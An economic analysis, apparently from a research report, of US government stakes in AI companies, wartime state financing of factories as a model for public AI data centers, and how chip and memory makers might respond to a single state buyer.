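Four companies are too few to prove that guaranteed sales explain the difference. Lithium Americas, for example, also depends on lithium prices. But the pattern makes sense, because a buyer's promise reduces the risk of building a factory, while issuing shares for money already promised only divides the same company among more owners.

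### Paying for permission

The government has also obtained control or revenue without buying ordinary shares. In June 2025 it received a "golden share" in US Steel in exchange for approving the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. According to the Cato Institute's *Year America Went Kinda Socialist*, the share gives the administration control over business decisions but no direct financial stake. For instance, the administration can veto plant closures.

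US Steel's share price is a poor measure of the cost of that veto. Nippon Steel was buying the whole company for cash, so the shares moved mainly with the chance that the sale would go through. Nippon Steel would bear the cost of keeping an unprofitable plant open, and it had decided the company was worth buying even with the veto.

Nvidia and AMD made a different bargain in August 2025, when they agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in exchange for export licenses. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* notes that a shareholder has a claim on profits. The chip payments come out of revenue, so the companies owe them even if the sales make no profit. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $50 to make, the $15 payment is 30 percent of the profit. If it costs $90 to make, the company loses $5 on the sale.

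The share price reaction to the deal would depend on what investors had expected, as well as on the cost of the payments. They could reasonably welcome the deal if they had expected a complete ban, since $35 of profit is better than none, but would dislike it if they had expected a free license. Such a charge would be much harder for an AI lab to bear than it is for Nvidia. At 15 percent of all revenue, it would have cost Anthropic about $2.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when the company already had an operating loss.

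### A stake in OpenAI

President Trump extended the idea of government stakes to AI labs in June 2026. He wanted to "create almost a partnership with the American public", according to a BBC report quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). On June 10 he said he would invite 12 or 15 AI executives to discuss giving something back.

OpenAI had proposed a government stake more than a year earlier. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested 5 percent, and that the government might seek similar stakes in other AI developers (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress. Nobody had announced a deal by early December.

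A 5 percent stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation and would be worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it is now seeking. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, without any taxpayer money. The deal would therefore not directly pay for any chips.

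OpenAI's owners could still gain from the gift if it made the government less likely to do something worse. They would break even if their remaining 95 percent became 5.3 percent more valuable. For the loss-making lab in the earlier example, lowering the yearly chance of seizure without compensation from 2 percent to 1.6 percent would raise its value enough to do that.

But investors might also be giving up a stake to remove a threat that the government created. Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion, and a threat of harsh regulation cuts that to $80 billion. The lab then gives the state a 5 percent stake, the threat disappears, and the other owners' shares are worth $95 billion. An event study that starts on the day of the deal would show a gain of almost 19 percent, even though the owners have lost $5 billion overall.

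Gans (2026), in *Equity as Tribute*, models this problem and concludes that owners' consent to a stake is no evidence of whether they benefit. A government with enough bargaining power pays nothing for shares in a company that depends heavily on government decisions. If it can first make the company more dependent, it will do so until the price falls as far as the law allows. Gans doesn't rule out government ownership, because a small passive stake can give officials a reason to care about a company's profits. The paper recommends capping the stake and setting a minimum price equal to what the shares would be worth without the stake. OpenAI's reported offer includes a cap on the stake but no price.

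Investors don't seem to have treated the proposal as a serious danger. After the talks had become public, OpenAI was seeking new funding this autumn at a valuation 47 percent above March's. Its revenue was also growing, so the increase doesn't isolate the proposal's effect, but any harm was too small to stop the company from seeking a much higher valuation.

### Nineteen days without two models

On June 12, 2026, two days after Trump's remarks about AI executives, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It lifted the controls on July 1. There is no evidence that the order was meant to get the government shares in the labs, but it showed how much a lab could lose through government action. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the arrangement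 that followed as licensing in practice. OpenAI had also limited the release of a model at the government's request.

The direct loss was small compared with Anthropic's value. If the two models had brought in half of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, 19 days without them would have cost about $1.8 billion, or 0.2 percent of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company in May. Some customers would have used its older models instead, which would have reduced the loss. A large fall in value would have had to come from investors' fear of longer orders in the future.

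Anthropic was still private, so it had no daily share price that could measure that fear. The available comparison is between its fundraising in May and its stock-market listing in November, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, 55 percent more than in May. Anthropic sold about 5.4 percent of itself to the public to raise $81 billion. At the May valuation, it would have had to sell 8.4 percent to raise the same amount.

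So Anthropic could raise money on better terms after the order than before it. That is good evidence that a short, reversed use of state control didn't cut the lab off from investors. It's weaker evidence that the order left its cost of capital unchanged, because the company's prospects had also improved. If investors had raised their profit forecasts by 80 percent and applied the same valuation standards, they would have valued the company at about $1.74 trillion. The actual price would be 14 percent lower than that, and extra political risk could be one reason.

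The May price may already have included some of that risk, since it came three months after Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. Investors may also have learned from the July reversal that the government would back down quickly. They might react very differently to an order that kept a lab's best models off the market for a year.

### The fall after the midterms

Investors reacted much more strongly to the congressional elections of November 3, 2026, which threatened data-center construction. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) reports that ten states had 41 local measures on data centers on the ballot, and voters backed some kind of restriction in all but one. Democrats won both houses of Congress. They also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which have more than 40 percent of planned US data-center capacity,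 after promising to pause or slow construction (Parekh).

On Thursday, November 5, the Nasdaq composite index fell 5.5 percent, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent and an index of chipmakers fell 12.3 percent. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that suppliers of chips, networking gear and other data-center equipment had the largest losses. AMD fell 17 percent, Dell 15 percent and the cooling and power company Vertiv 14 percent.

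The timing makes the cause harder to identify. The results were largely known on Wednesday, when Microsoft and Amazon rose and the Dow Jones index had its biggest gain in almost 19 months. By Thursday, small investors were selling heavily and funds that had borrowed to buy chip shares were closing those positions, so some of the fall came from forced selling. Dan Ives, an investment analyst, called the reaction excessive. On Friday the Nasdaq rose 1.1 percent, leaving it about 4.5 percent below Wednesday's close.

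The usual event-study formula would also understate the damage. If AMD normally moves twice as much as the S&P 500, the formula would attribute 8.8 percentage points of AMD's fall on Thursday to the broader market and only the other 8.5 points to the news. But the same news had helped push down the S&P 500, so some of those 8.8 points were also a reaction to the election.

Shares in the large cloud companies fell less than shares in their suppliers. One explanation is that a limit on new data centers makes existing ones more valuable. A company that can't build saves the construction cost and may be able to charge higher rent for the chips it has, so its shares could rise even as total investment fell. Judging a takeover by share prices therefore requires looking at suppliers as well as the companies that own data centers.

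So far there is little sign that companies have cut their plans. The morning after the election, OpenAI's senior leaders discussed whether to reset their data-center capacity for 2027, Parekh reports, citing the Wall Street Journal. One prominent AI investor thought 25 to 35 percent of next year's US construction could be at risk. But CoreWeave kept its 2026 capital expenditure target of $37 to $39 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Keeps Expansion Target as Voters Back Data-Center Limits* (2026), and its chief executive canceled a plan to sell his own shares.

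CoreWeave's target isn't strong evidence, since the year was almost over. The industry's main trade group promised to keep expanding but didn't say whether any company was delaying projects. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, doesn't take office until January 19. She campaigned on blocking new approvals until the state adopts safeguards, but has sounded more moderate since winning. Plans for 2027 and 2028 will show whether the fall in share prices foreshadowed a drop in investment or was mostly panic.

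Investors recovered their appetite for at least one AI company quickly, since Anthropic's record share sale came only two weeks after the fall.

### Do small stakes predict the reaction to a takeover?

Skeptics can object that these cases are weak evidence of how investors would react to nationalization. The government usually paid something for a small share and left the managers in charge. Together, the 37 deals that Jefferies counted were worth about as much as the four largest hyperscalers spend on capital expenditure in two weeks. Intel's other shareholders still owned about 90 percent of the company and could sell their shares if they disliked the deal. A takeover would end the owners' control and perhaps the company's sales.

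In 2025, the University of Chicago's Kent Clark Center surveyed finance economists about US government stakes in companies. With answers weighted by confidence, 67 percent agreed that government ownership measurably harms company performance, and more than 80 percent agreed that it substantially harms corporate governance. Jonathan Parker of MIT saw less harm in small nonvoting stakes, which resemble a tax on dividends, than in possible government meddling. Matteo Maggiori of Stanford distinguished a bank rescue from a "shakedown". The survey collected opinions and did not measure returns, but these distinctions suggest that a takeover could do harm out of proportion to the number of shares involved.

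Investors' reactions to small government stakes can still test one part of the argument. If investors had seen Intel's deal as the start of more seizures, they should have sold shares in the companies likely to come next. Instead, Rami and Griffin describe traders rushing to guess which companies the government would choose so they could buy first, evidently because they expected those companies to be subsidized.

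Market movements also give a rough upper limit on how much investors' fear of seizure has suddenly risen. By the earlier formula, if investors want a 10 percent return, a one-point rise in the yearly chance of seizure without compensation would cut the value of a company with a steady income by about 9 percent. Mollman reports that the Nasdaq's 5.5 percent fall in November was its worst day since April 2025. So neither the purchase of Intel's shares, nor Trump's remarks about AI stakes, nor the order against Anthropic caused a sudden one-point rise in the perceived risk across the technology industry. There could still have been a slower rise, or one confined to two or three labs.

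In 2009 the US Treasury took about 60 percent of General Motors as part of the company's bankruptcy, and it had sold every share by 2013. GM's old shareholders had already lost nearly everything before the Treasury took its stake, so the case resembles the rescue Schneier and Sanders propose much more than the seizure of a lab worth over a trillion dollars.

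## Could the state pay for and build the capacity itself?

If investors stopped paying for data centers, the US government could pay for them instead. In the Second World War, it financed most of the new factories the war required, and private companies ran them.

### Why companies wouldn't build for the war

In May 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt called for at least 50,000 military aircraft a year. US companies had built only about 30,000 aircraft of any kind between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories*. Allen (1944), in *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities*, reports that Congress paid for 4,000 planes in June but that seven weeks later the government had signed contracts for only 33.

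Companies feared being left with factories that nobody needed. The aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright turned down a government loan, at 3 percent interest, for the full cost of a new engine plant. It would have kept the plant and repaid the loan only as it sold engines to the military, with $800 due for each one. But military orders might have stopped long before the plant had paid for itself. The law also capped the company's profits at 8 percent of the contract price, and including the repayments in the engines' price would have made its profits look larger. Eugene Grace, who ran Bethlehem Steel, said of wartime expansion that "we are not warranted in spending our stockholders' money for the added plant."

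The military also wanted many plants built far from the big industrial cities to make them less vulnerable. *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) reports that firms would raise money to expand their existing factories, but not to build huge new ones in isolated places.

AI companies are in nearly the opposite position, because they have more customers than they can serve. They would become as reluctant as Curtiss-Wright only if a takeover or a slump put their future sales in doubt.

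### Leases from the Defense Plant Corporation

In August 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a Depression-era government lender, set up the Defense Plant Corporation to own factories and lease them to manufacturers. Clifford Durr, the lawyer who designed the leases, wanted the government to bear the risk that a plant would be useless after the war, and the manufacturer to bear the ordinary risks of running it.

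*Financing Industrial Expansion for War* (White, 1949) describes how this worked in the first lease, with the carmaker Packard. The corporation paid $8 million for machinery to make Rolls-Royce aircraft engines, and Britain, which would get two thirds of the engines, paid another $16 million. Packard paid the corporation $1,500 in rent for each engine it delivered to the US government. At the planned rate of 800 engines a month, about 267 of them for the US government, the rent would repay the $8 million in 20 months. If orders stopped earlier, the government would take the loss.

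Packard could buy the machinery later for its original cost plus 4 percent interest a year, minus either 10 percent depreciation a year or the rent already paid, whichever left the higher price. With simple interest, the machinery would have cost Packard at least $5.6 million after five years. These terms prevented a repeat of the army's practice in the First World War, when it often paid for factories through the price of supplies and let the contractors keep them.

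Some later leases charged only a token rent, and for a few large projects the government hired an operator instead of leasing out the plant. For example, private firms ran a $200 million steelworks in Utah and about $700 million of synthetic rubber plants on the government's account (Henderson, 1946, *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*).

The corporation could also start building before Congress had provided all the money. In about 70 percent of cases, the army or another agency paid part of the cost immediately and promised the rest if Congress approved it later. An agency that paid 40 percent up front could start two and a half times as much construction with the same budget. At the end of 1945, agencies still owed about $2 billion under these agreements.

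### What the government built, and how quickly

The Defense Plant Corporation had authorized $9.0 billion of projects by the end of 1945, although authorizations overstate spending. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation had invested $6.8 billion in war plants by June of that year. The army, the navy and other agencies also paid for factories directly. White estimates that the government financed two thirds of the roughly $25 billion the country spent on wartime industrial facilities.

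Three quarters of the corporation's authorizations went to four groups of industries. The amounts in the table are from Henderson, and the shares are from American Affairs, except for steel's share, which is also from Henderson.

| Industry | Amount authorized | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, engines and parts | $3.2 billion | 71% of the national industry |
| Aluminum and magnesium | $1.3 billion | 58% of aluminum, 90% of magnesium |
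| Steel and pig iron | $1.1 billion | About three quarters of wartime expansion, counting all RFC projects |
| Synthetic rubber | $1.1 billion | 96% of the national industry |

American Affairs reports that the corporation's small staff often approved an application and released the funds within a day. Yet the RFC and its subsidiaries had authorized only about a fifth of their wartime total by the end of 1941. They authorized another 43 percent in the first half of 1942, after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

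Bargaining with powerful suppliers caused some of the early delay. Alcoa was the only American producer of raw aluminum, and the RFC's head, Jesse Jones, personally took over the talks. Alcoa won a contract to run government plants for 15 percent of their profits, with the government covering any losses. A Senate report called the terms far too generous. The dispute took months, and less than a tenth of the new aluminum capacity was ready when the United States entered the war. A government that needed Amazon or Google to run its data centers could face similar bargaining.

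Results came quickly once the plants opened. Aluminum capacity grew nearly eightfold within four years, and the country built more than 96,000 aircraft in 1944.

The government got some equipment built at very little cost by promising to buy it. Toolmakers didn't want to expand without firm orders, so the RFC placed $1.9 billion of advance orders for machine tools and canceled each one when a manufacturer bought the tool. In the end, it paid for less than $3 million worth.

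Auditors later found that this speed had come with an "excessive disregard of cost" and records so poor that nobody could determine exactly how much the corporation had invested in each plant.

### The private alternative

Many bankers and business leaders wanted private money to pay for the buildup. In October 1940, Congress let companies deduct the cost of a certified defense plant from their taxable profits over five years. The usual deductions were 5 percent a year for buildings and 10 percent for equipment.

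For a $1 million building, this raised the yearly deduction from $50,000 to $200,000. At a tax rate of 40 percent, the owner would save an extra $60,000 in tax each year for five years. But deducting the full cost would save only $400,000 in tax. The owner would still have to earn the other $600,000 from customers, so the write-off didn't remove the risk that had stopped Curtiss-Wright.

Companies could also combine a private loan with a government promise to repay the building cost in 60 monthly installments. These contracts were complicated, and Allen found they became obsolete almost as soon as the Defense Plant Corporation began operating. The table draws on figures from White, Henderson and American Affairs.

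| Way of paying | Who bore the risk of an idle plant | Total | Companies that used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year tax write-off | Mostly the company | About $6.5 billion | Many firms, mostly for small projects |
| Repayment in installments | The government | $342 million | Ford, among others |
| RFC loan to the company | The company, up to what it had pledged | About $330 million | Kaiser, Reynolds, Cities Service |
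| Lease from the Defense Plant Corporation | The government | $9.0 billion authorized | Packard, U.S. Steel, Republic Steel |

Companies were more willing to pay for new capacity when they expected peacetime customers for it. Time's *Who Owns the U.S. War Plant?* put the government's share of new capacity at 41 percent in petroleum and 99.6 percent in explosives. Curtiss-Wright, which had refused the loan, returned to the RFC in 1941 for a simpler deal.

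Faster tax write-offs would do little to reassure AI investors now, because companies already get them. Since 2025, US law has let companies deduct the full cost of most new equipment, including chips, in the first year. At the 21 percent federal corporate tax rate, this deduction saves a company at most 21 cents per dollar spent.

### Selling the plants

Business leaders worried that the government would keep the factories and compete with them, so the law required it to sell the plants after the war where possible. In a survey reported by Time, executives expected the government to recover only 27 cents on the dollar. Garin and Rothbaum found that 18 large plants sold by early 1947 went for about 40 percent of their construction cost on average. Many were larger than any peacetime owner needed and required expensive changes.

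The sales took years. White reports that by September 1947 the RFC had handed over industrial property valued at $4.6 billion to the disposal agency, which had sold about a third of it. The government often sold Alcoa's wartime plants to competitors, which ended Alcoa's monopoly. Ammunition plants had no civilian buyers, so the government kept many of them and private companies ran them.

AI chips would probably do worse, because they lose value quickly. If they lost 30 percent of their value each year, they would be worth 17 percent of their cost after five years. The government would have to recover most of its money while the chips were in use.

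### Did the factories make the country more productive?

Garin and Rothbaum compared 90 counties that got large new government plants with 1,400 counties of similar population that didn't. The two groups had looked alike before the war, because the government chose sites mostly for security and available land. Over the next 40 years, family earnings in the plant counties were 5 to 10 percent higher. Men born there before the war earned about $1,200 a year more as adults, in 2020 dollars.

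These are strong results for the places that got the plants, but they don't show that the country as a whole gained, since some of the jobs might otherwise have gone elsewhere in the country. Data centers also employ far fewer people than aircraft factories did, so a county that got one would be unlikely to see the same rise in wages.

The economist Alexander Field argues that war production did little for the country's later growth. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025), he estimates total factor productivity, a measure of how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital. For manufacturing from 1941 to 1948, the calculation is roughly:

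productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labor growth

= 1.98 − 0.3 × 6.75 − 0.7 × 1.94 = −1.4 percent a year

Productivity had risen by about 3 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. The size of the later decline depends heavily on whether the government's factories are counted. The economist Robert Gordon showed in 1969 that the official figures for private capital left out $45 billion (in 1958 prices) of government-owned plants and equipment that private firms operated. Field used Gordon's data to add the factories back, which raised the estimate of manufacturing capital in 1944 by half. An earlier estimate that left them out showed productivity falling by only 0.55 percent a year (Field, 2018, *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*).

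Field attributes the decline to the sudden switch to new products. Workers became much faster at building a particular bomber or cargo ship, but the country stopped making most of those products when the war ended. Gordon disagrees and thinks manufacturers kept what they had learned. Estimates for the war years are less certain because the government controlled prices and was the only buyer of most weapons.

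Field's evidence suggests that a rushed state program may have little lasting value. It bears less on whether the state can build quickly, since the United States did get its aircraft. A nationalized lab's experience could also have little lasting value if it came from running secret military models with little use in the wider economy.

### How large would the bill be today?

The US economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year. The federal government borrows about $1.9 trillion a year and spends about $1 trillion on defense. The table compares these figures with four amounts the government might spend on AI. The second row uses the earlier estimate of how much building by hyperscalers might stop if the state took over both independent labs and ended their sales.

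| What the state might pay for | Yearly cost | Share of GDP | Compared with federal borrowing | Compared with defense spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing at recent rates | $90 billion | 0.3% | 5% | 9% |
| Hyperscaler building lost after a takeover | $50–250 billion | 0.2–0.8% | 3–13% | 5–25% |
| All capital expenditure of the four hyperscalers in 2026 | $730 billion | 2.3% | 38% | 73% |
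| The same companies' expected spending in 2027 | $1 trillion | 3.1% | 53% | 100% |

The government could afford the first two rows if Congress considered them urgent. But the labs' bills would grow from $90 billion. If they tripled each year, as OpenAI planned for 2026, they would reach $270 billion after one year and $810 billion after two.

The country took on spending on the scale of the table's last row during World War II. The RFC and its subsidiaries authorized $5.1 billion of plants in 1942, about 3 percent of that year's national output and well above the roughly 0.4 percent that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost at its peak. But the government also raised taxes, rationed materials and stopped the production of civilian cars, and gross private investment fell by two thirds between 1941 and 1943. Congress would be unlikely to accept such measures without a war.

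The government would also have to replace the chips long before it had repaid what it borrowed to buy them. Suppose it spent $250 billion on data centers, about two thirds of it on equipment with a six-year life. It would need about $28 billion a year to replace the equipment, plus $11 billion in interest if it borrowed at 4.5 percent.

### Budgets, bids and elections

Congress normally funds programs one year at a time and often misses its deadline. It then passes a stopgap law that usually holds programs to the previous year's spending and forbids new programs. This is especially a problem for a program that has to grow quickly. If a national AI program spent $100 billion one year and needed $300 billion the next, six months under a stopgap would give it $50 billion instead of $150 billion, delaying a third of the year's purchases.

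The Defense Plant Corporation avoided much of this because it could borrow through the RFC and reuse the rent it collected. Congress could create a similar fund for AI, but rent alone wouldn't let it grow fast enough. A fund that spent $100 billion on servers with a six-year life would recover about $17 billion of that each year, which would pay to replace the servers but not to add more.

Buying under government purchasing rules can take longer than construction. In 2018 the Pentagon asked for bids on a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It chose Microsoft in 2019, Amazon sued, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in 2021. It signed replacement contracts with four companies at the end of 2022, more than four years after first asking for bids. Congress could waive competitive bidding in an emergency, as the government did during the war. The government would then negotiate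 directly with a few suppliers, and might get more contracts like Alcoa's.

Elections add another risk. Congress approved $39 billion in grants for chip factories in August 2022, but the government did not complete the first award until September 2024. Less than a year later, a new administration converted Intel's remaining grants into an ownership stake. If President Trump started an AI construction program now, it would soon depend on a Congress that Democrats will control from January. A supplier that feared cancellation would want a higher price or more money in advance.

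Congress could reduce these risks by funding several years at once and agreeing in advance what it would pay suppliers if it canceled. It does this for some warships and aircraft. But chips change too quickly for a fixed five-year order, so a contract would have to let the government switch to newer models.

### How far behind are public machines?

The US government already owns large computers that contractors run. Private or university-led organizations operate 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The department's most expensive supercomputers, including El Capitan in California and Frontier in Tennessee, cost about $600 million each. Together, the four largest hyperscalers spent that much about every six hours in the third quarter of 2026.

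The government's El Capitan supercomputer has about 44,000 processors, each roughly equal to an H100 for AI work. That is less than 3 percent of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The government ordered El Capitan in 2019, and it reached the top of the world supercomputer rankings in November 2024. xAI built its first Colossus supercomputer, with about 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days.

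The comparison is a little unfair. El Capitan's main job is to simulate nuclear weapons, which requires more precise arithmetic than AI does, and its chips didn't exist when the government ordered it. The government also never tried to match the labs' budgets. The gap therefore shows how little experience the government has with AI computing at this scale, but it doesn't show how fast the government could build with a hundred times the money.

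The government has begun to rely on private capital for its own computers. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion partnership with AMD for two computers at Oak Ridge. The companies involved were to provide equipment and money, and to share the computing power. The department has also offered federal land at four sites where private developers could build AI data centers. This helps with land and permits, but investors would still pay most of the cost.

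### A Defense Plant Corporation for AI

A modern version could easily keep private operators, since cloud companies know how to run data centers and the government has used contractors in this way since 1940. Continuing to sell to private customers would be harder, but the government did this with synthetic rubber after World War II. It kept its rubber plants, had private firms run them, and sold the rubber to manufacturers until it sold the plants in 1955.

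| Arrangement | Precedent | Who repays the state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned, privately run, government work only | Explosives plants and nuclear weapons laboratories | Taxpayers | Depends on yearly budgets |
| State-owned, privately run, sales to the public | Synthetic rubber plants after the war | Customers | Could undercut private data centers |
| Privately owned, with a government promise to buy unused capacity | Advance orders for machine tools | Customers, with taxpayers covering the shortfall | Costs most in a slump |

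If the labs kept selling, a public data center could probably pay for itself at today's prices. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $41 billion to build, including $28 billion for equipment. Recovering the equipment's cost over six years and the rest over twenty would take about $5.3 billion a year. Interest at 4.5 percent and electricity would add roughly $2.4 billion a year at first. The total, before staff and maintenance, would be under $8 billion a year, compared with the roughly $11 billion a year Anthropic now pays for each gigawatt it uses.

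But cheap public capacity could drive out some private investment. A neocloud that borrows at 15 percent couldn't compete with a government that borrows at 4.5 percent and rents out chips at cost. Such companies would build less, and the state would have to replace their spending too. This mattered less in 1940 because private firms didn't want to build most of the plants.

The state could limit the damage by building only what private companies avoid, such as highly secure training sites with no commercial customers. It could also charge market rents on any capacity it leased to private firms. A promise to buy unused capacity would disturb the market less, and would cost little as long as customers kept renting nearly all of it. But if a takeover stopped the labs' sales, the state might have to buy much of the promised capacity at once.

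None of these arrangements would immediately create more chips or electricity. In 1940 the country had idle workers and factories that public money could put to use. In 2026 the hyperscalers are competing for equipment and power connections, so a government that spent another $100 billion might mostly outbid them. Public money would add more if private companies had cut their orders, because suppliers would then have spare capacity.

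## How would chip and memory makers respond to a single state buyer?

If a national AI program became the main buyer of AI chips, it could get manufacturers to build more factories than today's competing customers support, provided it guaranteed its purchases for long enough. If it used its power to force prices down, they would build fewer new factories.

### A bet on demand in 2030

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI processors, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of them. The processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that feed them data quickly. Nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

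TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that a contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to begin mass production, according to Focus Taiwan. A factory started in early 2027 would therefore begin mass production between 2030 and 2032. If the chipmaker also has to develop a new generation of chip technology, the whole process takes five to seven years, Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). A new memory factory takes only a little less time, needing more than three years to reach production, according to Samsung's July earnings call.

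Misjudging demand is expensive for memory makers. In 2023, after phone and computer sales slumped, SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) and cut its capital spending by roughly half.

All four companies are now expanding. The table's Samsung figures come from 권 (2026), *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*. Its SK Hynix figures come from 권 and 박 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, and 董, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. Its Micron figures come from 鲍.

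| Company | Capital spending | Long-term contracts |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $60–64 billion in 2026 | Plans capacity with customers years ahead |
| Samsung | About $58 billion on chips in 2026 | 10 large customers signed, 10 more in talks |
| SK Hynix | Sharp increase planned for 2027 | 14 customers, covering over half of 2027–28 capacity |
| Micron | About $25 billion in the six months from September 2026 | 26 agreements worth about $150 billion |

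TSMC's Wei said he believed each customer's forecast was truthful, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because together the customers were planning for more than the market could absorb. TSMC therefore checks whether their data centers have buildings, racks and power. In October it raised its 2026 sales forecast but left its capital budget for the year unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

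SK Hynix limits its risk by building factory shells early, then opening the clean rooms in phases and installing machines only as demand requires. If a takeover of the AI labs made future orders doubtful, the company could finish a building and leave it partly empty. Chip output could then fall short of current plans sooner than the long construction times suggest.

### What supports the bet today

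Chipmakers can risk adding capacity partly because they have many customers. Samsung's five largest customers, including Alphabet, Amazon and Apple, provide only about 24 percent of its sales (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*). SK Hynix's customers want more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory as it can supply, so if one canceled an order, another would take it.

Customers also share the risk by paying in advance. They have backed Micron's 26 take-or-pay contracts, some of which run to 2031, with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. That is about 21 cents for each dollar of contracted sales. In June the contracts guaranteed Micron at least $100 billion, with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit (banks' promises to pay), according to S&P Global (2026). SK Hynix's agreements usually last five years, let prices move within an agreed range,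 and also require deposits.

These contracts seem to have increased investment. In March, Micron expected to spend a little over $35 billion in its 2027 financial year, based on figures in Bloomberg's *Micron's Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026). By September it was planning about $25 billion for the first half and more for the second. Its chief financial officer said the contracts made demand predictable enough to start new factories, which have long lead times.

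The largest buyers have committed to buy far more than they purchase in a year. Alphabet's purchase commitments total $924 billion, equal to four to five years of its capital expenditure at the 2026 rate, though only some are for chips. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), about five times the $107.6 billion of data-center revenue it reported for its latest quarter.

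The labs buy few chips directly, so a takeover of OpenAI or Anthropic would leave most of these contracts in force. If the labs then needed less computing, cloud companies and Nvidia would still owe the chipmakers for what they had ordered. But a chipmaker deciding in 2027 whether to start building a factory needs customers for the 2030s, and few of today's contracts last that long.

### What a single buyer could do

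Economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony. Suppose each extra batch of chips costs more to make, so chipmakers would supply one batch at a price of $11 million, two at $12 million each, and so on. The first batch is worth $68 million to its user, and each further batch is worth $2 million less. Every batch sells at the same price.

| Batch | Value to the user | Price needed to get it made | What it adds to a single buyer's total bill |
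|---|---|---|---|
| 15th | $40 million | $25 million | $39 million |
| 16th | $38 million | $26 million | $41 million |
| 20th | $30 million | $30 million | $49 million |

Competing buyers would purchase 20 batches at $30 million each, because every batch up to the 20th is worth at least its price. A single buyer would stop at 15. To get the 16th, it would pay $26 million for that batch and another $1 million for each of the other 15, a total of $41 million for a batch worth $38 million. It would therefore buy a quarter fewer chips and pay 17 percent less for each.

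A single buyer could push prices lower still once a factory existed. If a factory cost $20 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, its owner would accept $2 billion a year rather than close it, even though that would never recover the construction cost. Chipmakers would foresee this and might not build, as with the mines in Vernon's theory.

The same buyer could instead increase supply by taking on risk. Suppose the $20 billion factory would earn $32 billion over its life, after running costs, if demand was strong, but only $4 billion if demand was weak. If both were equally likely, the average would be $18 billion and the chipmaker wouldn't build. If the state guaranteed at least $10 billion, the average would rise to $21 billion and the chipmaker would build. The state would pay $6 billion if demand was weak and nothing if it was strong, or $3 billion on average. Amazon would have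 less reason to offer this guarantee alone, because Google and Microsoft would also benefit from the extra chips.

The guarantee has to last well beyond the factory's opening. If construction and preparation took four years and the factory then earned $5 billion a year, a five-year guarantee signed at the start would cover only a quarter of its $20 billion cost. The guarantee would have to last eight years to cover it all. Federal multiyear contracts normally cover five years at most, although the Pentagon gave MP Materials a ten-year price guarantee.

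For now, a state buyer would have little power over prices, because it would face only one leading contract manufacturer and three memory makers, all with other customers waiting. Memory makers could afford lower prices. SK Hynix's operating margin was 80 percent in the third quarter (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*), so a 30 percent price cut would still have left it at about 71 percent. But SK Hynix would have no reason to accept the cut while others would pay more. The danger would come in the next slump, when the state might be the only large customer left.

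### Chips for missiles and the Moon

The early integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one piece of silicon, is the most encouraging precedent. The US military and NASA bought nearly all of them at first. Texas Instruments supplied circuits for the Minuteman II nuclear missile, and Fairchild supplied them for the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft. The economist John Tilton published these figures in 1971:

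| Year | US production | Average price | Share bought for defense and space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $50.00 | 100% |
| 1964 | $41 million | $18.50 | 85% |
| 1966 | $148 million | $5.05 | 53% |
| 1968 | $312 million | $2.33 | 37% |

Dividing the value of production by price gives about 80,000 circuits in 1962 and 134 million in 1968. The government at first paid high prices for small numbers of circuits, and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply. A buyer that held down prices by buying less would have reduced output instead. Government purchases grew from $4 million to about $115 million over those years, but private purchases grew from almost nothing to nearly $200 million.

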